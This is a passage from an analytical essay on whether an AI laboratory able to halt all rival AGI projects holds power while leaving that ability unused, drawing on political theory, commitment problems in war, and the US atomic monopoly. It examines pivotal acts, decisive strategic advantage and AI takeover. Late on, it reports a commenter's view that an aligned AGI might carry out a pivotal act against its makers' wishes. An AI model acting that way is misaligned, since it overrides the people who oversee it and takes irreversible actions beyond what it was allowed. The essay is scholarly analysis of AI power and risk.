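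One can also read Dahl's formula as covering unused power, because it compares what people would do in two situations, and both probabilities exist before anyone acts. If a rival has a 95% chance of closing when the laboratory orders it to, and a 1% chance otherwise, the laboratory's power over it is 0.94 even if the order never comes. But the 95% is hard to establish when nobody has seen the laboratory give such an order.

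Dahl knew that researchers would often have to use a substitute measure of power. When he and two colleagues ranked 34 American senators by influence, they used votes because they had no systematic record of what each senator had done beforehand. A senator who guessed what the majority would do and voted with it could have ranked first. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon, and said that in such a case the Senate has power over the senator.

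He also thought it nearly useless to say only that one actor has power over another, because this leaves out the scope of the power, meaning which of the other's actions it affects. The laboratory might have a power of 0.94 over whether its rivals train an AGI and a power of zero over how much tax their governments collect.

### Capacity and exercise

The political theorist Peter Morriss, in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), objected that people who look for power in observed behaviour confuse having a capacity with using it. Whisky has the capacity to make people drunk even while the bottle is sealed. Dahl had partly avoided this objection by writing "can get", but his research method had to rely on what people actually did.

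Steven Lukes came to agree that power can be held without being used. His 1974 essay had defined power through its exercise, as one party affecting another against the other's interests. The second edition of *Power* (Lukes 2005) reprints the essay but corrects it in new chapters, which treat power as a capacity that agents "may or may not exercise". An actor that meets no resistance may have no occasion to use its power, and Lukes did not want to call it powerless for that reason. On this view, the idle laboratory already has power over its rivals, and its restraint only affects how it uses that power.

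Morriss also warned against mistaking power for the resources that provide it, which he called the vehicle fallacy. He distinguished ability from "ableness", which also depends on circumstances. Poor people have the ability to eat caviar but not the ableness, because they can't afford any. Similarly, a laboratory whose AI could design machines to destroy its rivals' chips has an ability without the ableness if it has no factory to build them in. Keith Dowding has replied that resources are a fair measure of power if one measures them in relation to other people's. On this view, an inventory of the laboratory's chips is more useful, but only when compared with its rivals' defences.

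*Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) discusses the philosopher Brian Barry's way of testing for power when nobody resists. Barry defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and power as the ability to overcome opposition. If Mexico's interests happen to match those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier, but not more powerful. A laboratory that is content with how the world is going might therefore be lucky, powerful, or both. The test is to ask what would happen if others opposed it.

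Lukes and Haglund warn that distinguishing luck from power can hide power. Dowding suggested that capitalists are "systematically lucky", because elected governments depend on a growing economy and tend to avoid policies that hurt business. Lukes and Haglund reply that governments avoid these policies largely because of how capitalists would respond to them. Capitalists can constrain politicians just by going about their normal business, without intervening in politics, so calling the result luck is misleading.

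### The rule of anticipated reactions

The political scientist Carl Friedrich described this kind of influence in the 1930s and returned to it in a chapter of *Man and His Government* (1963). He called it the rule of anticipated reactions. People adjust their behaviour to how they expect a powerful actor to react, so the actor influences them without doing anything. For example, a minister may drop a bill because she expects parliament to reject it. No vote takes place, so a researcher who studied only votes would conclude that parliament had no part in the decision.

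If the laboratory's capability were common knowledge, it could influence others a great deal without being used. A rival might postpone a training run that it thought would alarm the laboratory, or a government might give up a plan to break the company up. The laboratory would not have made a threat in either case, and the strategist Thomas Schelling thought that the power to hurt works best when held in reserve. Even Dahl's requirement that an action come first may be met, since somebody had to make the capability known.

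But anticipated reactions depend on what people believe. A laboratory that was bluffing would get the same deference as one that really could halt its rivals, at least until somebody tested it, and a laboratory that kept a real capability secret would get none. People may also misjudge what the powerful actor wants. Suppose the laboratory would like its rivals to publish more of their safety research, but they publish less because they are afraid of drawing its attention. The laboratory has unintentionally made them do the opposite of what it wanted. Dahl called this "negative power". His example is asking his son to stay at home and mow the lawn, when the request always makes the boy go swimming.

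### Pettit's kindly master

Philip Pettit is the best-known modern defender of republicanism, a philosophical tradition that goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. Republicans understand freedom as the absence of domination. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) starts from interference. Someone interferes with your choice by removing one of your options, penalizing it, deceiving you about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these.

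Another agent dominates your choice just by having the power to interfere with it more or less at will. Pettit gives the example of an employer who could fire you for speaking about politics but lets you say what you like. You are speaking with your employer's permission, which Pettit says gives you latitude but not liberty.

The classic example of unused power is the kindly master. *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019) applies it to slavery in the American South and to marriage in the nineteenth century. Some masters and husbands had no wish to interfere, and the people under them were better off for it. But the slave or wife could act freely only as long as the master or husband stayed well disposed, so he dominated them as much as a cruel man would have.

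According to Pettit, a master of good character still dominates, because he could change his mind. Only a check that he doesn't control can prevent this. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) illustrates the point with one of Pettit's cases. You give a friend the key to your drinks cabinet and make him promise to return it only 24 hours after you ask. When he makes you wait, he interferes with your choice, but on your terms, so he doesn't dominate you. He would dominate you if he made you wait because he had decided it was good for you.

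The laboratory's promise to leave its rivals alone, even if sincere, is no defence against the charge that it dominates them. A court that could reliably stop the laboratory would be a better defence. Lovett and Pettit note that republican theorists disagree about whether the people at risk must control the power themselves or whether laws and allies can do it for them. An American court might protect the laboratory's American rivals well enough, but Chinese rivals would depend on the goodwill of both the court and the laboratory.

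For Pettit, an agent dominates others only if it knows about its power over them, but they need not know. A laboratory with a secret capability to halt every rival would therefore dominate its rivals, even if they learned of it only years later. A laboratory would not dominate its rivals if its staff had not yet discovered that its model could halt them, or if it might acquire that capability next year. Pettit says that domination is a possibility in such cases, and people should worry about it only in proportion to its probability.

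How many people the laboratory dominates depends on what it can do to them. Pettit thinks domination matters most when it affects the basic liberties, which are important choices that everyone in a society can exercise at the same time, such as speaking, moving house and making contracts. Building an AGI that might kill everybody is unlikely to count as a basic liberty. A laboratory that could only block AGI projects would dominate its rivals in one choice, and Pettit would probably not say that it dominated them as persons. If the transfer argument is right and the same means also gave it access to banks and communications networks, it would dominate billions of people with no interest in AI.

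### Freedom and the probability of interference

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the rival liberal view that freedom is the absence of interference, think Pettit gives too much weight to what merely could happen. Simpson recounts Kramer's example of a gentle giant, the closest case in this literature to the idle laboratory. The giant could do whatever he liked to his neighbours but lives as a recluse. Kramer accepts that the giant dominates them but denies that this makes them less free, since the giant is not going to interfere.

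Liberals can still explain what is wrong with having a kindly master, because masters can change. If the chance that the laboratory would start halting its rivals were 2% a year, the chance within 20 years would be about 33% (1 − 0.98^20). The rivals would have much less freedom over that period than they seemed to have in any one year. Carter and Kramer add that people who must flatter a powerful person to be left alone have already lost the option of doing what they want without flattering anyone.

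Carter and Shnayderman (2018) take the objection further in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*. They argue that if the mere possibility of a constraint makes people unfree, however unlikely it is, then everyone is unfree nearly all the time.

Pettit replies that there are two things to worry about, the probability of interference and being under somebody's power. The second remains a complaint however unlikely that person is to use the power. He has also argued that if freedom were only a matter of probability, slaves could free themselves by flattering their masters. The point about flattery answers this argument only where the flattery is necessary. Where the master would have been kind anyway, the two sides disagree about whether the slave is unfree, and Simpson fears that the debate is stuck there.

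Kramer and Pettit both say that the gentle giant dominates his neighbours. They disagree about whether the neighbours are free, which is an important question, but someone could answer it either way and still think that the idle laboratory has power over its rivals.

### Simpson's three masters

Simpson's objection is more damaging, because he tries to show that everybody is always dominated. He imagines a slave with three benevolent masters. No master is strong enough to interfere with the slave alone, but any two together could. If one master's goodwill doesn't make a slave free, the goodwill of three shouldn't either.

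Simpson then describes a village in India where upper-caste people once attacked Dalits, the lowest group in the caste system, for using the communal well. Suppose all the villagers have sincerely given up caste prejudice, so a Dalit can now draw water without worrying. Only the villagers' own convictions prevent them from attacking him together, and convictions do not count as a check by Pettit's standard. Anyone who lives among other people is in the same position, including kings, presidents and generals.

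Pettit can't easily say that only single agents dominate, because he relies on ordinary citizens being able to resist their government together. Simpson argues that if the people have that power, they also have the power to gang up on any one citizen. Simpson's example of power held jointly is a nuclear launch that requires three officials to turn their keys at the same moment, so they can start a war together but not alone.

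If Simpson is right, the laboratory may well dominate everybody, but so do countless groups of strangers, so domination alone doesn't make it the world's master. He concludes that republicans should drop the requirement of an outside check, and that everyone's freedom depends partly on other people's virtue. On this view, the laboratory would threaten its rivals' freedom only if its restraint were unreliable.

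Lovett and Pettit answer that people who might join forces don't yet have the power to act together. They describe a woman who runs every evening through a park with many people living nearby. Any two of the residents could attack her successfully if they worked together. But even if two of them wanted to, they couldn't do it until each knew the other was willing and they had a plan, such as a place to meet. In a healthy society, asking around would be risky. By contrast, the customers of a café in the segregated South all knew that if one of them told a Black visitor to leave, the others would back him up. Lovett and Pettit say those customers dominated the visitor even if they let him drink his coffee.

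Lovett and Pettit's conditions help to explain why the laboratory's position is unusual. The world's governments, acting together, could close every AI laboratory, but they have no way of deciding to do so. They therefore dominate the AI companies by Simpson's reasoning but not by Lovett and Pettit's. A laboratory already meets Lovett and Pettit's conditions if its staff will follow the chief executive's orders and it has a tested method of halting its rivals.

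The reply has a weakness. Lovett and Pettit concede that the slave with three masters might reasonably fear them even if the masters had never discussed acting together, because they could so easily start. They attribute this fear to the probability that the masters will acquire a power, which they distinguish from already having one. But then the slave's fear depends on a probability, as Carter and Kramer would expect, and it is not obvious why he should care much whether the masters have the power already or will probably acquire it.

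### Kolodny on inferiority

Niko Kolodny thinks republicans have misdescribed what people dislike about being under another's power. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), he calls the idea of domination an unstable mixture of two concerns, the danger that somebody will invade your body or property and having a lower place than someone else in a social hierarchy. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that the second explains more. He too complains that republicans make domination inescapable, because some possible group could always form and interfere with you. Pettit answers, as he answered Simpson, that such a group doesn't yet exist as an agent.

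Kolodny thinks that only natural persons can be one another's inferiors, and that it makes no sense to rank an individual below a company. On his view, the laboratory as an organisation could not make anybody its inferior, and presumably neither could an AI system acting for itself, but a chief executive who personally controlled the capability could. Pettit thinks any agent can dominate others. He counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve some goal in varying circumstances, guided by its picture of them, and many AI systems would meet that description.

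Kolodny also says, as Pettit reads him, that a difference in power makes one person inferior to another only when it shows in how they relate. The stronger person may use the power or welcome having it, or the weaker may submit by showing fear, or gratitude that the other has held back. On this view, a chief executive who could halt rival AGI projects but never mentioned it would not lower anybody's standing. But if rival executives began thanking her for her patience, they would be treating her as their superior, whether she wanted it or not. Kolodny objects less to hierarchy that is brief, easy to escape or confined to one part of life, and a capability that affected only AGI projects would be confined in this way.

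### Where the verdicts part

The theories differ most over whether anyone else needs to know about the capability.

| Theorist | Idle holder with a known capability | Idle holder with a secret capability |
|---|---|---|
| Dahl | Has power if others change their behaviour because of it | Has no observable power, though an order might work |
| Morriss, Lukes | Has power | Has power |
| Friedrich | Influences everyone who adjusts to it | Has no influence |
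| Pettit, Lovett | Dominates those it could interfere with at will | Dominates them just as much |
| Carter, Kramer | Reduces freedom by the chance of interference, and by what people do to please it | Reduces freedom only by the chance of interference |
| Simpson | Dominates, as many groups do, but threatens freedom only if its restraint is unreliable | The same |
| Kolodny | Makes others inferior if it is a person and somebody flaunts or defers to the power | Makes nobody inferior |

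Most of these theorists would agree that a well-known holder has power over the people it could interfere with, but it doesn't follow that it controls the world. Power over people depends on what an actor could do to them, but an actor directs events to the extent that they go the way it wants and would have gone another way if it had wanted something else.

A master can have power over a slave all day without deciding what the slave does. If a kindly master doesn't care how his slave spends the day, the slave may decide to go fishing. The master could have sent him to dig a ditch instead, so the fishing depended on the master's will, and Pettit has a point when he says of a similar employer that its will is "ultimately in charge". But the master didn't choose fishing, and he would have been equally content if the slave had slept.

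Domination is easier to achieve than a singleton, because a laboratory that could overpower everyone would dominate them even if it would never enforce any limit on them. If it were willing to enforce only one limit, such as a ban on any rival overtaking it, it would control whether that happened and leave everything else to other people.

An actor can also direct events without dominating anyone. A researcher who publishes a much better way to train models may, within weeks, change what every laboratory does, as she hoped. Yet she cannot interfere with any of them, and they are free to ignore her.

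Someone who can only block things can still steer the outcome by blocking often enough. Suppose a committee chair can strike out any of a hundred proposals but can't write one. If she strikes out ninety-nine, she has chosen the result, though only from what other people proposed. A laboratory could shape the future of AI in the same way, by halting every project except the ones it liked, but then it would be using its power. It still couldn't make anybody build a system that nobody had thought of.

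The laboratory could also use threats to gain power over matters it couldn't affect directly. Dahl's professor got a student to read a book by threatening a failing grade, which worked because the student would rather read than fail. Similarly, the laboratory might tell governments that it would close their AI projects unless they changed their tax laws. This power would be limited by how much each government valued its projects. A government might rewrite its patent law to save them, but it would be very unlikely to give up a province.

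Being the most powerful in one respect does not make an actor the most powerful overall. Dahl compared his near-certain power to bring ten students to an examination with the New Haven police department's power to stop about half of the drivers near his office from overstaying their parking time. He didn't think anyone could say which was greater, since there is no natural scale that combines how many people an actor can affect, in how many matters, and how reliably. The same difficulty arises in comparing a laboratory that could almost certainly halt two hundred AI projects with the American government, which has less reliable power over far more people and matters.

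Because of Friedrich's rule, the idle laboratory may still have some control over events in which it never intervenes. Governments that believe it has strong views on AI policy, and know what those views are, may follow them without being asked. The extent of this influence depends on how accurately they guess its views and whether they think it would ever act. Governments convinced that it would never halt a project would have little reason to follow its wishes, although by Pettit's standard it would dominate them as much as before.

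## Whether the capability can credibly be left unused

Even if the idle laboratory sincerely promises never to halt a rival project, its rivals could doubt the promise, because the laboratory's reasons for keeping it will change as they catch up. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which an actor can't make a believable promise because everyone can see that it will later have reason to break it.

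Fearon, a political scientist who doubts that AGI could overcome nuclear deterrence, gave the classic account of this commitment problem thirty years earlier. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) describes two gunslingers. Each would most like to kill the other by stealth, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Both would gain from an agreement to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff to enforce it, neither can trust the other not to shoot him in the back. Repeated meetings don't help, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't punish the other for breaking the agreement.

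Fearon's account of preventive war is closer to the laboratory's case. A state that is growing stronger would like to promise its neighbour that it won't exploit its strength later. Both know it will be free to demand more once it is stronger, so the neighbour may attack now because it "fears the peace it will have to accept". Fearon assumes that each side understands the other's motives perfectly and that neither is especially greedy, so the distrust comes from the situation and good character doesn't remove it.

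*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power can cause several kinds of war, because the temporarily stronger side uses its power to lock in a gain before it weakens. Let d be the share of the disputed goods that fighting would destroy, and Δ the coming rise in the rival's chance of winning. A declining state that cares enough about the future prefers to fight now if Δ(1 − d) > d, that is, if delaying the war would reduce its expected winnings by more than fighting would destroy. If a war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, Δ has to exceed 0.25. The state would then attack a rival whose chances are about to rise from 30% to 60%, but not one whose chances are about to rise from 30% to 50%.

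While the laboratory is approaching the capability, it is the rising power, and its rivals have a reason to stop it before it succeeds. If it gains the capability but leaves it unused, it becomes the declining power, because its rivals keep improving. Unless it can stay ahead without interfering with them, it will eventually have to use its advantage or lose it. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that a preventive attack might appeal to a state that had already developed AGI and was determined to preserve its lead. If such an attack stopped every rival for long enough, it would be a pivotal act.

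### The last year of an advantage

Suppose this is the last year in which the laboratory could still halt every rival. If it acts, it suffers a loss C from arrests, retaliation, lost customers and violating its own scruples. If it does nothing, a rival builds an AGI with probability h, and the laboratory suffers a loss L. A laboratory that minimizes expected loss refrains only if C is greater than hL.

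Suppose the laboratory would lose C = 40 by halting its rivals, while restraint carries a probability h of losing L = 100. In January the laboratory puts h at 0.3, so the expected loss from restraint is 30 and it holds back. In October a rival publishes surprisingly good results, and the laboratory raises its estimate to 0.5. The expected loss from restraint is now 50, so it acts. The threshold for acting is h = C/L, or 0.4. The laboratory's promise of restraint in January was honest, but anyone who had done this calculation would have believed it only for that month, not for the whole year.

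Restraint in earlier years is even weaker evidence, because a holder that waits can still change its mind. Suppose that a year earlier there is a 5% chance of an immediate breakthrough by a rival, and that the laboratory will learn over the year whether the final h is 0.1 or 0.5, which are equally likely. Acting at once means a loss of 40. Waiting means an expected loss of 5 from the year's risk, plus 0.95 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 40), or about 29 in all. The laboratory therefore waits and looks peaceful to outsiders, yet there is a 47.5% chance that it will halt every rival the following year.

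The size of L matters as much as the size of h. Somebody who thinks a rival's AGI would kill everyone might put L at 10,000, which lowers the tipping point to 0.4%. The people with the strongest safety reasons for a pivotal act would therefore be the least able to promise credibly not to carry one out. But they would also have reason to fear their own AI. If it had a 20% chance of getting out of control during the act and doing the same damage, h would have to exceed roughly 20% before acting made sense. Their decision would then depend almost entirely on whether they trusted their own AI more than their rivals'.

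Having the capability may raise the holder's estimate of h. A commenter under Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* argued that a team able to destroy all competing projects should conclude that others are close behind, and that AI regulation has failed, since it didn't stop the team itself. Somebody replied that a sensible team would have worked this out long before, and that destroying the competition might take only a month of looking for software bugs, which would be weak evidence of how fast AI is advancing. The original argument still has some force, because few companies would plan as if only they could make such a discovery.

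### Why a holder might not press its advantage

These sums apply to a holder that acts whenever waiting has the higher expected loss, and human organisations often don't behave that way. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether a project with a decisive strategic advantage would use it to form a singleton, and gives several reasons why people might not. People rarely stake all their savings on an even chance of doubling them, and a state won't usually risk all its territory for a 10% chance of expanding it tenfold. Both bets are fair, so an agent that cared only about the expected amount would accept either if the odds were slightly better. Most people value what they already have more than the same amount again.

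People also follow rules that don't aim at the best expected result, such as settling for a good enough outcome or refusing to do certain things whatever the benefit. Bostrom thinks decision-makers often seem to be playing a social role rather than pursuing a goal. They also know that revolutions tend to disappoint the people who make them, so they hesitate to take an irreversible step that nobody has taken before. Conspirators have to worry about each other, and attempting to conquer the world would usually require enormous sacrifices.

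Bostrom argues that none of this need hold back an AI. Its goals might make each further gain worth as much to it as the last, it might be less confused about the consequences, and a single agent has no fellow conspirators to fear. The cost of a takeover would also fall as the leader's technology improved, whoever the leader was. He imagines a country so far ahead that it could disarm all the others at the press of a button, without hurting anyone, or persuade their populations to give up their weapons. If that reduced C from 40 to 5, the country would act as soon as h passed 0.05.

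Not all of these reasons apply equally to the narrower act of halting rival AGI projects. A government that wouldn't gamble for more territory may still fight to keep what it has, and a rival's AGI might threaten that. Caution about gains could explain why a holder conquers nobody, but it doesn't adequately explain why the holder would let a rival overtake it. Moral rules, uncertainty and internal quarrels would restrain it from both conquest and halting rivals, so they are probably better grounds than fear of risk for trusting a human holder.

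Pimpale's definition in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* requires a willingness to use the advantage, even if only in retaliation. Under this definition, the laboratory in the example gains a decisive strategic advantage in October without becoming any more capable, provided its means were already strong enough. Under Bostrom's definition, it already had the advantage before October.

Bostrom's usage better describes what a holder can do, while Pimpale's is closer to what its rivals want to know. A rival deciding whether to attack would be glad to learn that the laboratory would never act, but it can't easily tell a refusal that would last through October from one that wouldn't. Pimpale also expects an actor willing to use such an advantage to use the first one that works, because competitors might catch up and a later opportunity might be less certain, especially if the actor can't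 see clearly what the others are doing.

### Threats held in reserve

A holder might get what it wants without using its capability, because others fear what it could do. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling distinguishes taking something by brute force from making somebody hand it over. Brute force works only when someone uses it, but a threat can work without being carried out, so violence can play a part even where things are peaceful. His example is Denmark, which submitted because of what the Germans could have done to it and came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards.

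According to Schelling, a threat works only if the victim knows how to avoid the harm and expects that giving way will avoid it. The ability to halt a rival's project is therefore poorly suited to persuading the rival to close it. If the laboratory threatens to close the project by force unless the rival closes it, the rival loses the project either way, and may as well carry on in case the laboratory is bluffing. The threat is stronger if carrying it out would destroy other things the rival values, such as the chips that run its profitable services. It is also stronger if the laboratory demands something other than closure, such as access for safety inspectors, because the rival can then save its project by agreeing.

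Strategists call using a threat to make someone act compellence, and using one to keep someone from acting deterrence. Compellence runs into the commitment problem again here, because a rival that lets the inspectors in this year has no guarantee that the laboratory will spare its project next year, when the laboratory may have more reason to stop it. The laboratory also can't reassure everybody and frighten them at the same time. Schelling points out in *The Art of Commitment* that persuading others that one would fight takes more than a military capability. It also requires having the intention to fight, or deliberately acquiring it, and making other people believe in it.

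None of this works for what Pimpale calls covert capabilities, such as an AI company's hidden swarm of drones. He thinks usually only states can hold capabilities that still work once everyone knows about them. Covert ones tend to do more harm because their owners have to use them to benefit from them. The United States can gain much from nuclear weapons it never fires, but a company with a secret means of halting its rivals gains only the option of acting later.

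That option may not last. If the secret had a 3% chance of leaking each month, the chance of a leak within a year would be about 31% (1 − 0.97^12). A company that expects to lose its capability as soon as the secret leaks has another reason to use it soon, even if its rivals are making no progress.

### What rivals do in the meantime

Critch thinks that planning to halt rivals does harm long before anyone can do it, because staff change jobs and word gets out. Other companies learn that the laboratory is prepared to break into their systems or destroy their equipment, and their employees may fear for their safety if the operation goes wrong. This gives them more reason to reach AGI first and to take risks on the way. Critch also expects pressure within the laboratory to use a powerful technology once it exists, before competitors can shut the team down or defend themselves. Even a manager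 who sincerely promised restraint would have to resist that pressure.

*Claim*, a short EA Forum post, models an AI race as a game in which two equally capable agents each decide whether to pursue AI aggressively, and any attempt may end in catastrophe for both. If the winner will immediately take control of all other AI development, only one attempt matters. If the winner will leave the loser alone and both agents race, both attempts must go well to avoid catastrophe.

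An example shows why this changes the agents' behaviour. Suppose each attempt has a 60% chance of catastrophe, which both agents value at −1. A safe AI is worth 1 to the agent that builds it and 0.5 to the other, and having no AI is worth 0. An agent that expects the other to race, and expects the winner to take control, gets −0.4 on average by staying out and −0.3 by joining in. Each therefore races if it thinks the other will, although both would be better off if neither did. If the winner would leave the loser alone, joining in is worth −0.72, compared with −0.4 for staying out, so the agent stays out. Racing alone is worth −0.2, which is less than the 0 from having no AI, so neither agent starts.

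In this example, a believable promise of restraint would prevent the race only if both agents think AI is very dangerous. If they put the risk of each attempt at 5%, they would race regardless of what the winner intended to do. Another commenter under Critch's post similarly doubted that pivotal-act plans add much to a race that already has many causes. That seems right about the companies of 2026, which compete for customers and investors as well as for AGI.

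Critch's alternative is for a laboratory to show its surprising new capabilities to neutral, influential outsiders, who can then help to regulate AI. He thought it was a mistake to assume that one company would have to do everything itself. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth replied that the world had not banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them, even though regulators had plenty of ideas for a ban and scientists had shown many frightening results. Wentworth argued that aiming for a unilateral act was far more likely to succeed than aiming for a joint one, even after accounting for how everybody else would react. Critch answered that Wentworth was still judging the act apart from the effects of intending it.

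About a year later, Wentworth conceded that events had counted somewhat against him, because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping dangerous AI work, though he still didn't expect a ban. Their disagreement affects how far anyone can trust a laboratory to leave the capability unused. If outsiders can restrain the rivals, h stays low and the laboratory has little reason to break its promise. If Wentworth was right the first time, the laboratory will one day face a dangerous rival that nobody else will stop.

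States may act before they know whether the laboratory will use the capability. Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to sabotage any project that seems close to giving a rival a monopoly on power, and call the resulting deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction". Burying the data centres to protect them would make them take three to five times as long to build, and saboteurs could strike during construction.

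Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a promise of restraint hardly matters, because a project that loses control of its AI threatens other states as much as one that keeps control. If they are right, no project will ever have the capability and leave it unused, since rivals will have sabotaged every project that got close. They think this prospect will deter states once they recognise it. But a state can sabotage a project only if it knows how advanced the project is, and outsiders have misjudged even how much computing power went into Anthropic's released models.

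Mueller places more weight on what leaders believe than on what an AI can do. They might attack a laboratory that is far from having the capability, or ignore one that already has it. He advises a country leading the race against an anxious rival not to oversell AGI as a weapon, though he admits that companies seeking investment have a strong incentive to do so. He also argues that China might not attack an American project, either because it would rather follow closely and copy, expecting to put the technology to better use, or because it doubts that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

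Mueller thinks deterrence could hold, partly because leaders are usually unwilling to take large risks knowingly when they go to war. Fearon doubts that German leaders' fear of Russia's growing strength produced the war in 1914 by itself, though it made them more willing to risk one. Fearon's commitment problem would probably work in the same way here, making an attack on the laboratory more likely but not certain.

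AI 2027 (Kokotajlo and others, 2025), a scenario of the race to superintelligence, forecasts that the race between countries will end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender". The leading country gains a decisive technological and military advantage by default, so the others press for an agreement and may fight if they can't get one. In one of the scenario's two endings, the United States makes a deal that gives China's AI resources in deep space in return for its cooperation.

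"Effective surrender" is the outcome most like living alongside a leader that has the capability but leaves it unused. The other countries would keep their governments, but they would have missed their last chance to prevent the leader from doing as it liked. Whether a deal would be better for them depends on whether the leader could bind itself to keep it.

### Ways for a holder to bind itself

A laboratory cannot make its restraint credible just by announcing it. Fearon shows that a rival learns nothing from a statement of intention that requires no sacrifice if every kind of speaker would make it, and a laboratory that planned to halt its rivals next month would also deny having such plans. To be believed, a laboratory has to make a sacrifice that an insincere one would refuse to make, or change what it will later want or be able to do.

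A penalty for acting would change the laboratory's incentives. In the earlier example, with C at 40 and L at 100, an additional penalty above 10 is enough to stop the laboratory when h is 0.5, but the penalty has to exceed 50 if h might reach 0.9. Somebody must also be able to impose the penalty after the laboratory acts. Courts, police and armies could still punish a laboratory that could only block AI projects, but not one that could defeat every government, so penalties would restrain only holders whose power fell well short of controlling the world.

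The holder could give up some of its power before others attack it. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by transferring or limiting the sources of its new strength. In the old European balance of power, a state that won territory was expected to let the others make gains too. A laboratory might similarly share its models with its rivals or give them seats on the body that controls its AI.

Rivals would have to believe a laboratory's offer to share its ability to halt projects. Bostrom recalls the Reykjavík summit of 1986, where Ronald Reagan proposed to share American missile-defence technology with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev saw no reason to believe him when the Americans wouldn't even share their technology for milking cows. If the laboratory did give its rivals an equal ability to halt projects, each of them might want to use it first. In Powell's model, if fighting destroys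 20% of what is at stake and whoever strikes first wins 65% of the time, no peaceful settlement can give both sides as much as they would expect from striking first. If the first striker wins only 60% of the time, one can.

A laboratory can limit its use of the capability without spreading it to others by requiring several people to approve. Suppose five people must all approve an order to halt rival projects. If each has a 60% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all five agree is about 8% (0.6^5). This protects well against one reckless chief executive. It protects much less in an emergency that alarms everyone, because if each person is 95% likely to agree, the chance that all five agree is about 77%. Rivals would feel safer if one of the five were their own representative, but the laboratory might then build a second system that didn't need the representative's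 approval.

Outside inspectors could look for a second system, and for preparations to use the first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states could demand inspections by threatening sabotage, and cite the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, are doubtful about verifying limits on AI because its civilian and military uses look almost the same and are closely integrated. Inspectors would need to see a great deal, which could expose trade secrets and military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe would prefer a cartel of leading states and companies that made military AI recognisable, for instance by requiring it to run on distinct hardware.

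Inspections might show whether a laboratory was building weapons, but a system that finds flaws in software could be switched within hours from protecting rivals' networks to breaking into them. Inspectors would also have to raise the alarm before the laboratory could act. They might manage this with a factory full of drones, which takes months to build, but hardly with a cyberattack that takes an hour.

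Mueller suggests that a country could deliberately leave its AI infrastructure open to attack, so that rivals could punish it for misbehaving. This reassures them only if they think the punishment would hurt enough, and the same weakness might tempt them to strike first. He also warns that when a country's actions contradict its words, rivals will judge it by its actions. A laboratory that races ahead while promising restraint would be an example.

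The laboratory could go further than any of these measures and destroy the capability by deleting its models and dismantling its equipment. But it couldn't easily prove that it had kept no copies, and its engineers would still know how to rebuild everything. If rebuilding took six months, rivals would have six months' warning at best. Deleting the models also wouldn't slow other projects, so the next company to acquire the capability might be one that had never promised not to use it.

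A holder with nothing to fear from courts or armies might still depend on its AI's cooperation. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 tells them not to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It tells them to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, remains accountable and acts openly. A secret, forcible attack on every competitor would do badly on all three, although a model might judge differently if it believed the attack would prevent a catastrophe or if a government had lawfully ordered it. A company whose AI would reliably refuse such an order doesn't really have the capability.

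The company that trains the refusal into a model can also train it out, though, and might do so precisely when h was high. Rivals would need a way to check both the model in use and any later version the company kept to itself. The AI might also have its own view of what to do. One commenter under Critch's post doubted that a well-aligned AGI would knowingly allow an avoidable risk to everyone's survival, and thought it plausible that some such systems would carry out a pivotal act whatever their makers wanted. Rival laboratories would presumably think of this too, and would then have to trust the AI as well as the company, because the company's promise would be no evidence of what the AI would do.

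## Two advantages that were not pressed: the American atomic monopoly and a withheld AI model

Between August 1945 and August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its leaders expected the Soviet Union to build its own eventually, and some officers, scientists and philosophers urged them to attack before that happened, but they never did. This is probably the closest historical parallel to a laboratory that could halt its rivals but chooses not to.

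Dialogue Review, following Bostrom, treats the monopoly as a chance to create a singleton. The United States could have destroyed the Soviet nuclear programme in a first strike, or used its position to set up a world government with itself at the centre. Whether it had that chance depends on how many bombs it had and what they could do, which almost nobody outside the government knew.

### The size of the arsenal

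Senator Brien McMahon complained in a 1949 speech that only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred (Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010). The Department of Energy has since declassified the numbers, and its figure for 1948 is fifty. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives a higher number for every year, but both series begin with a tiny arsenal that grew quickly after 1947.

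| Year | Bombs (Department of Energy) | Total power in megatons (Department of Energy) | Bombs (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 |

The hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in November 1952 released 10 megatons, the explosive power of 10 million tons of TNT, according to Holloway in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. That was more than twice the power of the entire 1949 American arsenal.

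American war plans needed far more bombs than existed. The first joint plan, from 1946, called for dropping 196 atomic bombs on 20 Soviet cities if the Soviet Union attacked an American ally, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans*. The United States then had about ten. By the Department of Energy's count, it did not have 196 until 1950, after the monopoly had ended. The planners also expected to lose up to 35% of the bombers.

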